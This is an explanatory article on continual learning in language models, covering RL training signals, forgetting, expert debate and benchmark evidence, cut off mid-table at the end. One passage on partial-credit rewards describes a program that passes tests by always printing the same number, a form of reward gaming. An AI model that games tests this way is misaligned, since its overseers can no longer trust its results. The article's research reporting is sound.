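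Groups in which every attempt fails seem more worrying. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems a model failed on every attempt and the model's performance. This is only limited evidence that such failures hold back training, because a worse model would fail more problems completely anyway. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives a better idea of the harm. After ordinary GRPO training on a hard set of problems, the model could solve only about 35% of them even once in 16 attempts. The rest were in what the paper calls the dead zone, where practice produces almost nothing to learn from.

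### Getting something out of failure

One remedy is to stop subtracting the group average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a score of +1 for every right attempt and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of how the rest of the group did. If all 64 attempts fail, the update makes all 64 less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might write must add up to 1, so other attempts become more likely. These include any right answers, but also countless wrong ones the model hasn't tried yet, and the update does nothing to single out the right ones.

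Partial credit gives training more direction. Suppose four programs all fail a problem but pass 0, 1, 2 and 3 of its ten tests. With rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.15, and the update favours the program that passed three. This helps if passing three tests is a step towards passing ten. If the program passed them by always printing the same number, training will reinforce a method that won't lead to a solution. *GRPO++* (2025), a paper on training a model to reason about skin diseases, warns that when every attempt in a group is poor, scoring them against each other still rewards the least bad one.

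A third option is to start with easier problems or make the hard ones easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and has it finish. The software adjusts the length of this head start to keep the success rate near a target, and gives none for problems the model can already solve. If half a solution raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 99.9%. But somebody must already have a solution, which isn't true of the problems people most want AI to solve.

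Under ordinary RL, an attempt that runs to thousands of words gets one number at the end. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, compares this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) to sucking supervision through a straw. Written feedback can give a model much more information, including why it failed. A programming error message, for example, can show which line crashed and what value it received.

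*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes one way to use written feedback. The model makes an attempt, reads feedback on it and tries again. Training then teaches the model to produce the improved answer on its first try, without the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea word by word. It compares the words the model would choose after seeing the error message with those it chose before, and trains the model towards the better-informed choices. When applied to one hard question at a time, the method gave the model the same chance of finding an answer in a third as many attempts.

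Both methods put into the model's weights a lesson it could otherwise use only while the lesson was in its context. A released model lacks that step. The methods also show that models can sometimes learn from failure during training. Plain GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of identical failures, but researchers have several ways around this, provided that something can judge the attempts or explain what went wrong.

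Tworek thinks RL today is limited by how readily an attempt can be judged a success or failure. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, but an author may wait years to find out whether a book is any good. A company's founder may need five to ten years to learn whether an early decision was wise or just lucky, according to *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI*. Even a model that updated its weights every night couldn't learn from a failure that nobody had noticed yet.

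### Fragile training

Tworek also called AI training "fundamentally fragile" and said that it "explodes" without enormous effort to keep it on track.

This can happen even with a single weight. Suppose a network's error is w², so the best value of w is 0. The slope of the error is 2w, and a training step with step size α gives

new w = w − α × 2w = (1 − 2α)w

With α at 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 goes to 0.8, then 0.64, and continues towards 0. With α at 1.1, it goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and the error grows with every step. A large model has billions of weights that affect one another, and a step size that was safe earlier in training may become too large later. Engineers therefore limit the size of updates and watch the error closely. If it rises sharply, they can go back to a saved copy of the model.

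RL is riskier in one respect because the model generates its own training data. If a bad update cuts its success rate from 10% to 0.1%, most groups of 64 attempts will contain no successes. The model then loses much of the signal that could have helped it recover.

A model that kept learning after release would have to handle all this without engineers watching each user's copy. It would also have to avoid catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities during training on new material. This can happen even when the error on the new material falls smoothly. Javed says updating a whole model on a single example damages what it has already learned, which is why companies use large batches.

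Tworek thinks people are much sturdier than models. He marvels at how rarely people "crash out and start talking gibberish" after hearing something new, and he calls human learning "anti-fragile". That word usually describes things that get stronger from shocks, but his example shows only that people withstand shocks. Javed gives the more impressive example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk at all, but who can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

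*Teaching AI to learn* offers a partial explanation. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and largely separately from one another, while the neocortex changes more slowly. A standard language model does not have separate fast and slow systems like these.

But evolution also prepared the brain over a very long time. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, an ability it must have inherited. It is therefore a little fairer to compare a child with a trained model that is learning something new than with a model whose training starts from random numbers. Tworek's point still holds in that comparison, since a trained model can lose old skills while it learns a new one.

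### Does AGI need continual learning?

Tworek told Core Memory that people don't have a separate mode for learning, and that models will remain limited until they too can learn directly from the data they meet, The Decoder reported. Together with what he said on Unsupervised Learning, this gives an argument with four steps:

1. However much a company trains a model before release, the model will meet problems that the training didn't prepare it for.
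2. To solve some of them, it will have to change what it knows after its first ideas fail.
3. Text in the context can't change its knowledge enough, so its weights have to change.
4. A system that stays stuck on such problems isn't AGI.

Few people would dispute that training leaves gaps, or that hard problems require learning along the way. Most of the disagreement is about whether the weights have to change. The last step of the argument is a matter of definition, and Tworek admits that definitions of AGI are personal. He thinks people ten years ago would have called today's coding models AGI, according to *Jerry Tworek*, the summary of his Core Memory interview. But he wouldn't use the term for a model that can't "get unstuck on solving a problem".

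Tworek's definition of AGI requires a model to get itself unstuck, but it doesn't require the model's weights to change. A model with fixed weights would meet this condition if it got unstuck by running experiments and keeping good notes. His argument therefore still depends on the claim that context and notes aren't enough, which he can't establish through a definition of AGI.

Karpathy uses another common definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. By that definition, AGI would need continual learning only if some valuable jobs can't be done without it, so the question is easier to test.

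### Those who agree with him

Rich Sutton, the RL pioneer who co-founded Oak Lab, is more critical of language models than Tworek is. In *Richard Sutton* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he argued that they have no goal in the outside world, so in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. He said they might predict how a person will reply, but an unexpected reply won't change them. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that models do change course mid-problem when they reason that an approach is wrong.

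Patel was right about a single task, and Sutton accepted that a model looking for a mathematical proof has a goal of a sort. Sutton's criticism therefore applies less well to reasoning models during training, when they receive rewards. It still applies after release, when the rewards normally stop.

Sutton's other argument doesn't depend on goals. He says the world is so much more complex than any mind that everything a mind knows is a rough approximation. The best a mind can do is fit its approximations to the part of the world it is in and revise them when it moves. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning. When his interviewer at Sequoia Capital suggested that chatbots already store memories about their users, he answered that "their weights never change."

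Karpathy's reasons are more practical. He said in October 2025 that agents couldn't yet replace an employee or an intern, partly because "you can't just tell them something" and expect them to remember it. He compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago, and the context to working memory. People seem to move the day's experiences from working memory into longer-term memory while they sleep, and models have no equivalent stage. But he also said agents were weak at using computers and limited in perception, so he treats continual learning as one of several missing pieces. He expected the work to take about a decade.

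### Those who think context may be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest case against Tworek's position when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He thinks pre-training and RL may give models such broad skills that they have much less to learn on the job. They can learn the rest from their context, which he described as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of how people learn at work. He said a new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work.

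He also said that a context of a million tokens can amount to days or weeks of human learning. That fits ordinary reading speeds, since a million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute 50 hours. At that speed, someone who read full-time for six months would get through about 20 million tokens. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mainly of training models on longer texts and finding enough memory on the chips to run them.

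Patel wasn't convinced. He said context lengths had grown quickly until GPT-4 Turbo and much more slowly since, and that users reported worse results when the context got very long. Amodei answered that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter texts than the model later has to handle. Patel also thought programming was a special case, because the code itself serves as a written memory of the project and few other jobs leave such a complete record.

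Patel's own example was video editing. A good editor spends months learning what he and his audience like. Language models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, he said, but he had no way to help them improve as he would with an employee. An editor's taste is hard to write in a note, because neither the editor nor Patel could fully explain it. A model could perhaps infer it from every past edit. Amodei expects one to do so, also drawing on the audience's comments and Patel's answers to its questions.

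Pachocki also expects learning in context to get much better, and he says in the transcript Chiang published that it needs far less data than RL. He thinks a company with good examples of its own work may eventually be better off putting them in the context than training a model on them. Since he counts this as continual learning, part of his disagreement with Tworek is about what the term covers.

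Other sceptics claim less. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people, and expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from it. According to Transformer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world without continual learning. Tworek could accept this and still deny that such models were AGI.

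Amodei doesn't rule out that Tworek is right. He said only that the existing methods "may just be enough", and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Patel asked when he would no longer have a reason to prefer a human editor who had worked for him for six months to an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, and put the odds at about even.

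## Does the evidence bear him out?

Researchers have separately tested whether a model can correct itself during a task, whether RL teaches it anything new, and whether an agent carries lessons from one task to the next. Tworek's claim has held up least well on the first question and best on the third.

### Correcting a mistake without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models solve a problem, review their own work and then answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

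The researchers then let the model continue only when its answer was wrong, which in effect told it when it had made an error. GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models' basic weakness was in judging whether their own reasoning was correct.

Some of the improvement with this help probably came from eliminating wrong options. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. Once the first answer is ruled out, two different random guesses from the remaining four will include the right one half the time. That alone would have raised the score to about 88%. But answers to GSM8K problems are hard to guess, and GPT-3.5 still improved there from 75.9% to 84.3%.

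All these models came before o1, which learned in training to notice and fix many of its own mistakes. The 2023 result is therefore mostly of historical interest, though it still matters whether a model works alone or with a reliable check.

### Apple's puzzles

When The Decoder reported Tworek's remarks, it linked them to a "reasoning collapse" that Apple researchers had found in reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

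Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost zero for every reasoning model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the researchers gave them the solution steps to carry out. On the puzzles it failed, Claude often settled on an early wrong answer and used up the rest of its reasoning without correcting it, which is close to what Tworek complained of.

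*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but Apple's program had counted those cases as failures.

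Lawsen also argued that the full answers were too long for the models' output limits. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000, but Claude could write only 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

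Apple's researchers dropped the impossible cases and the largest towers from a revised version but defended their main result. The collapse began at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and with eight disks the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen had already accepted that the models failed well before they reached the limit, but thought they were choosing to cut their answers short.

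Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model writes each token correctly with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the model would succeed 77% of the time, but at 99.9% it would succeed only 8% of the time. The score can therefore fall steeply without a sudden failure of reasoning. But the formula holds only if the model never notices and corrects its mistakes, and its ability to do that is in dispute.

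In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer was no obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule or getting closer to a solution.

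That is a clear case of a model getting stuck, but the models got no feedback during these puzzles when they made an illegal move or went in circles. A coding agent, by contrast, can run tests and read the error messages. Apple's researchers excluded tools because they wanted to study the reasoning itself, so their results provide little evidence of how far a model can get with such feedback.

### Three days on one problem

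In November 2026, a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an important open problem in quantum computing theory. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system used a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI gives the example

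f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the average, over all possible inputs, of the squared change in f when that bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. Under the conjecture, some bit must always have an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. Here v measures how much the polynomial's value varies, and d is its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term.

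It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls posing the problem with Andris Ambainis in 2009 and blogging ten years later about a solution that turned out to be wrong.

PSI's system had a great advantage over the models that attempted Apple's puzzles because it wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a step fails, Lean reports where the problem is and what remains to be shown. A system can then repair the step or abandon the approach, and submit the proof again. PSI's announcement doesn't describe the failed attempts, so it isn't clear how many bad ideas the system abandoned, or why.

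Two weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

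The Riemann hypothesis proof is a greater mathematical achievement but weaker evidence about whether a model can get itself unstuck. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. When the work stalled, Alpöge rather than Claude may have found the way forward.

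The proof does show how much a search can achieve with a reliable checker. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean could check an argument of that length line by line, which no person could have done.

Tworek said in January that people lose hope quickly once a model fails. By November that was no longer true of the best systems when they worked on problems with a dependable check. PSI describes running copies of an existing Anthropic model and doesn't mention retraining it during the work. If the model's weights stayed fixed, the result also counts against his view that a model must change its weights to get past a really hard problem. His complaint is still plausible for work where there is no way to identify the mistake, such as Patel's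 video editing.

### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Researchers also disagree about what a model gains from its attempts during training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the measure from the Codex paper. A model's score on a single attempt shows how reliable it is, and its score over hundreds of attempts shows which problems it can solve at all.

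The two scores can move in opposite directions, as in this invented case with two problems.

| | Before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, but even with many attempts it can now solve only problem A, while the original could eventually solve both.

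Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a test called Minerva, the original version of a 32-billion-weight model could solve about 9% more of the problems than the trained version within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a solution rarely passes all its tests by chance.

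They concluded that RL mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find. If so, Tworek is nearly right about training too, because a model would learn to repeat its successes but would learn little from problems it always failed. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

One reply, associated with the 2025 paper *ProRL*, was that RL needs to run longer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also mention evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can add new ability. They gave models a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then ran ordinary RL, and repeated this for three rounds. The average pass@256 score rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas RL without the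 solutions lowered it by 0.5. This result agrees with Yue and colleagues more than it contradicts them, since the new ideas came from the stronger model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 score, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, is falling. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't improve the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. In their experiments, the model learned during ordinary RL to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell.

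The researchers then trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. The model would have learned nothing from these under ordinary GRPO, so they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1. This raised pass@256 above the original model's score on the harder tests.

But the gains were small. The researchers' full method, which concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, the American olympiad qualifier, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the 30 problems. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the score didn't change. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

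RL may add more when a model uses tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a search agent on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original model solved 77 and the RL-trained one 81. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original didn't, and the original solved one that the RL-trained model didn't. That difference could easily be luck, since six coin tosses split 5–1 or more unevenly 22% of the time.

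Their comparison with imitation is stronger. A third model learned from expert solutions to the same 200 training problems and solved only 73 questions. Of the questions that just one of these two models solved, the RL-trained model solved nine and the imitation-trained model solved one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The RL-trained model seems to have learned something by practising that the other didn't learn by copying good examples, mainly about how to use the information it found.

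*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. After three rounds of RL, an agent's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. But 16 attempts may be too few for a conclusive comparison, because the original models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more than that to match their RL-trained versions.

More evidence for the sceptics has also appeared. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could already solve every problem within 64 attempts, and its chance of solving one on a single attempt averaged 23.5%. These were easy problems, though, and the disagreement is mainly about hard ones.

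*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that both sides may be right. RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That fits most of these results. Models can learn from failure during training, but they often need outside help to solve really new problems. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so RL could affect the largest models quite differently.

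### From one task to the next

A test of learning across tasks has to separate what an agent has learned from what it could already do. *ContinualSkillBench* does this by running the same tasks in two ways. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) contains five series of 100 tasks, arranged so that methods from earlier tasks can help with later ones. After each task the agent gets feedback and may write or revise "skills", which are saved instructions it can use again. The researchers compare this with a run in which the agent does each task independently:

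Δ = score in sequence − score on independent tasks

If an agent solves 62% of the tasks when it does them in sequence and 50% when it does each one independently, experience raises its score by 12 percentage points. An agent that solves 90% either way has a higher score but gains nothing from experience.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also measures gains from experience instead of raw scores. Its tasks include software engineering, database queries, strategy games and epidemic forecasts. The agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to use something they had learned earlier. Leaving past experience in the context worked better than using software designed to manage an agent's memory. This gives some support to Amodei and Pachocki, who expect a lot from learning in context, but the researchers also found plenty of room for improvement.

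Saved skills help agents, but not reliably. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 realistic tasks to compare several ways for agents to write skills from experience. Every method did better than having no skills, but none was consistently best. The skills worked well for tasks with clear, repeatable steps and poorly for open-ended ones. Stronger models didn't consistently write better skills, which doesn't fit well with Lambert's view that larger systems will make the problem go away.

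*Continual Learning Exam* is the most ambitious of these tests. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, which an agent must pass in order, using what it learned in earlier ones. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in only 23.3% of the tasks.

Those low scores don't by themselves show a failure to learn. Suppose an agent has a steady 75% chance of passing any level it reaches. It will complete all five levels about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24) and pass about 46% of all the levels, because each failure also shuts it out of the levels above. That is close to the actual result. To find out whether the best system was learning, one would also have to start it at the later levels without its earlier experience and see how much worse it did.

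By November 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to AI research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent works through a series of machine learning projects, writing and running its own experiments. The researchers measure whether experience from earlier projects changes where it starts, what it tries and how good its final result is.

Tworek's claim holds up best here. Agents can do better on a later task because of an earlier one, but the gains are uneven. In the systems that Asawa, Zhong and their colleagues tested, the gains come from text the agent has kept, not from a lasting change in the model. PSI's run is a more hopeful example. After its system proved the conjecture, PSI set it to work on related problems, and along the way it improved the original result twice. The system could build on a saved proof that Lean had already checked, whereas in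 most jobs an agent's notes about what went wrong may be mistaken.

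## How could a model keep learning after release, and what are the risks?

An alternative to keeping notes is to keep training the model after release. Companies rarely do this, partly because training a neural network on something new tends to damage what it learned earlier, and partly because it is hard to guarantee how a model that keeps changing will behave. Since 2025, researchers have made real progress on the first problem but much less on the second.

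### Why new training damages old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even in the two-weight model of flat prices, price = w × area + b. With w at 5,000 and b at 20,000, the model correctly prices a 50-square-metre flat at 270,000. Suppose it now has to learn that a 100-square-metre flat costs 620,000, which is 100,000 more than it predicts. Training on the large flat alone raises w to about 6,000 and barely changes b, because the error is 100 times as sensitive to w as to b. The model now prices the large flat correctly, but its prediction for the small one has risen to about 320,000.

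The model can fit both prices exactly, with a w of 7,000 and a b of −80,000. Training on the large flat alone doesn't find these values, because the small flat no longer affects the error, but training on both together would. Mixing old examples with new ones is called replay. It works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, consider it inefficient, because the stock of old examples grows with everything the model learns. The usual alternative is to discard the network and train a new one on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

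In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model forgets individual facts as it learns new ones. They invented the facts so the model couldn't already know them. One was about a metal called Zorvathine, which melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty facts, one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

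To find out where the benefit came from, they then taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the training style separately for the first fact and the later ten. The table shows the share of questions about the first fact that the model could still answer.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts taught with varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
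| Original fact taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How they taught the original fact made no clear difference, but later training made a very large one. So careful teaching did not clearly protect the fact from careless training afterward. This is a problem for a model in public use, because nobody knows what it will have to learn next.

Even 46% is poor compared with the untrained model's score of about 91%, under more lenient marking, when the fact was in its context.

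A network trained for a long time on changing data can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Rich Sutton (now of Oak Lab) and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They gave image networks a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats from houses. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, even though the tasks hadn't become harder. A simulated ant that had been improving at walking began to fail every time, although its environment hadn't changed.

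In the ant's case, most of the network's units had gone dormant. The researchers prevented this by resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step. With that change, the image networks kept learning, apparently indefinitely. A similar test on large language models was far too expensive at the time. Most experiments on language models still teach only a few skills or a few dozen facts in sequence, too few to show whether the models would lose their ability to learn in the same way.

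### Better notes

One way to avoid forgetting is to leave the model's weights unchanged and improve the agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ACE, which gives the same model three roles. The generator attempts a task, the reflector uses the attempt and its outcome to work out what helped and what went wrong, and the curator writes the lesson as a short entry in a playbook, which goes into the context for later attempts. Each entry has a count of how often it has helped or misled the model, and an ordinary program merges new entries into the playbook and removes duplicates.

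Keeping separate entries protects the notes from the model's own editing. In an earlier method, the model rewrote all its notes after each task. In one step, they shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122. The model's accuracy on AppWorld, a test in which agents use everyday apps such as email, fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

With ACE, the average AppWorld score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 42.4% to 59.5%. The model didn't need the correct answers, because it could learn from signals such as whether its code ran. Without a reliable signal, the notes could make results worse. When the model had no correct answers to learn from, its score on labelling items in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) extends the idea by having an agent also improve the procedure for writing notes.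 This method reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

Knowledge stored in notes can also be lost. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. One method, GEPA, improves a model by repeatedly rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology, because the instructions had been rewritten for the new subject.

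### Changing only a few weights

If lessons damage one another because they share weights, it might help to change fewer of them. The most common economical method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a large table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

new W = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 65,536 weights between them, or 1.6% as many. The product BA can still alter every entry in W, so training a small number of weights doesn't confine the change to a small part of the model.

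Lin and colleagues found a way to confine it. They replaced one layer of their model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model consults only a small number for each token. Training every slot that the model consulted still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore gave each slot a score:

score = share of look-ups × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

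The first factor is the slot's share of all look-ups made while the model processes the new material. In the second, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and n is the number of those batches in which the model also used the slot. A slot that the model used in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because ln 1 is 0. For a slot used in only nine, the second factor is about 4.6. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that are distinctive of a document. When the model learned single facts, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

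The researchers taught models with about 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts, one after another, then tested them on unrelated general knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% when training could change every weight and by 71% with LoRA. With the sparse method, they fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

A company would have to build such a memory into its model from the start or add it later. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been pre-trained. It reports that sparse updates caused little forgetting, while training the whole model made it much worse at mathematics.

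O'Neill and colleagues had less success with a different way of keeping lessons apart. They penalised each new LoRA update for overlapping with earlier ones, which cut the overlap by more than half. The model answered 46.7% of the harder questions about earlier facts, compared with 44.4% without the penalty, which is no clear improvement. The overlap was already very small without the penalty, so something else must have caused most of the forgetting.

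All of this concerns facts, which a model can often look up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope sparse updates will eventually help agents with skills such as programming, where there may be nothing suitable to look up.

### Models that write their own lessons

Since varied examples work so much better than repetition, somebody has to write them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, give the job to the model that has to learn. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

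1. The model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of things that follow from it. If the passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the model might add that nobody could have crossed it during the First World War.
2. A training program updates a copy of the model on the self-edit, using LoRA.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If its score has improved enough, the program trains the original model to write more self-edits like that one.

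The last step is RL, which rewards the model for writing useful lessons rather than for answering questions. After this training, the method raised the share of correct answers about new passages from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own lessons also worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, so a good lesson for one model may not be the best one for another.

The researchers also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, where a self-edit specifies how to vary the examples and train on them. The self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the RL. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so the successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve.

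SEAL is close to what Tworek asks for, because the model helps update its own knowledge. But people choose the passages and worked examples it learns from. An agent that fails at a task would first have to work out what to learn from the failure.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote, which may be very unlike its own. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL causes much less forgetting than this kind of fine-tuning for the same improvement on a new task, and used a small network to work out why.

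The network had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone, but it only had to tell odd from even, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. In supervised training, they picked one arbitrary set of correct labels and trained the network to copy it. In RL, they rewarded any correct answer, so the network could mostly keep the answers it already tended to give. It learned the rule either way, but with RL it lost less of its ability to recognise clothing.

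The difference lay in how far each kind of training moved the network's answers. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the original network gives answer y, and q(y) is the probability after training. The table shows an invented case in which two trained networks are equally accurate on a picture of a 4.

| Answer | Original | Network A | Network B |
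| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% | 96% |
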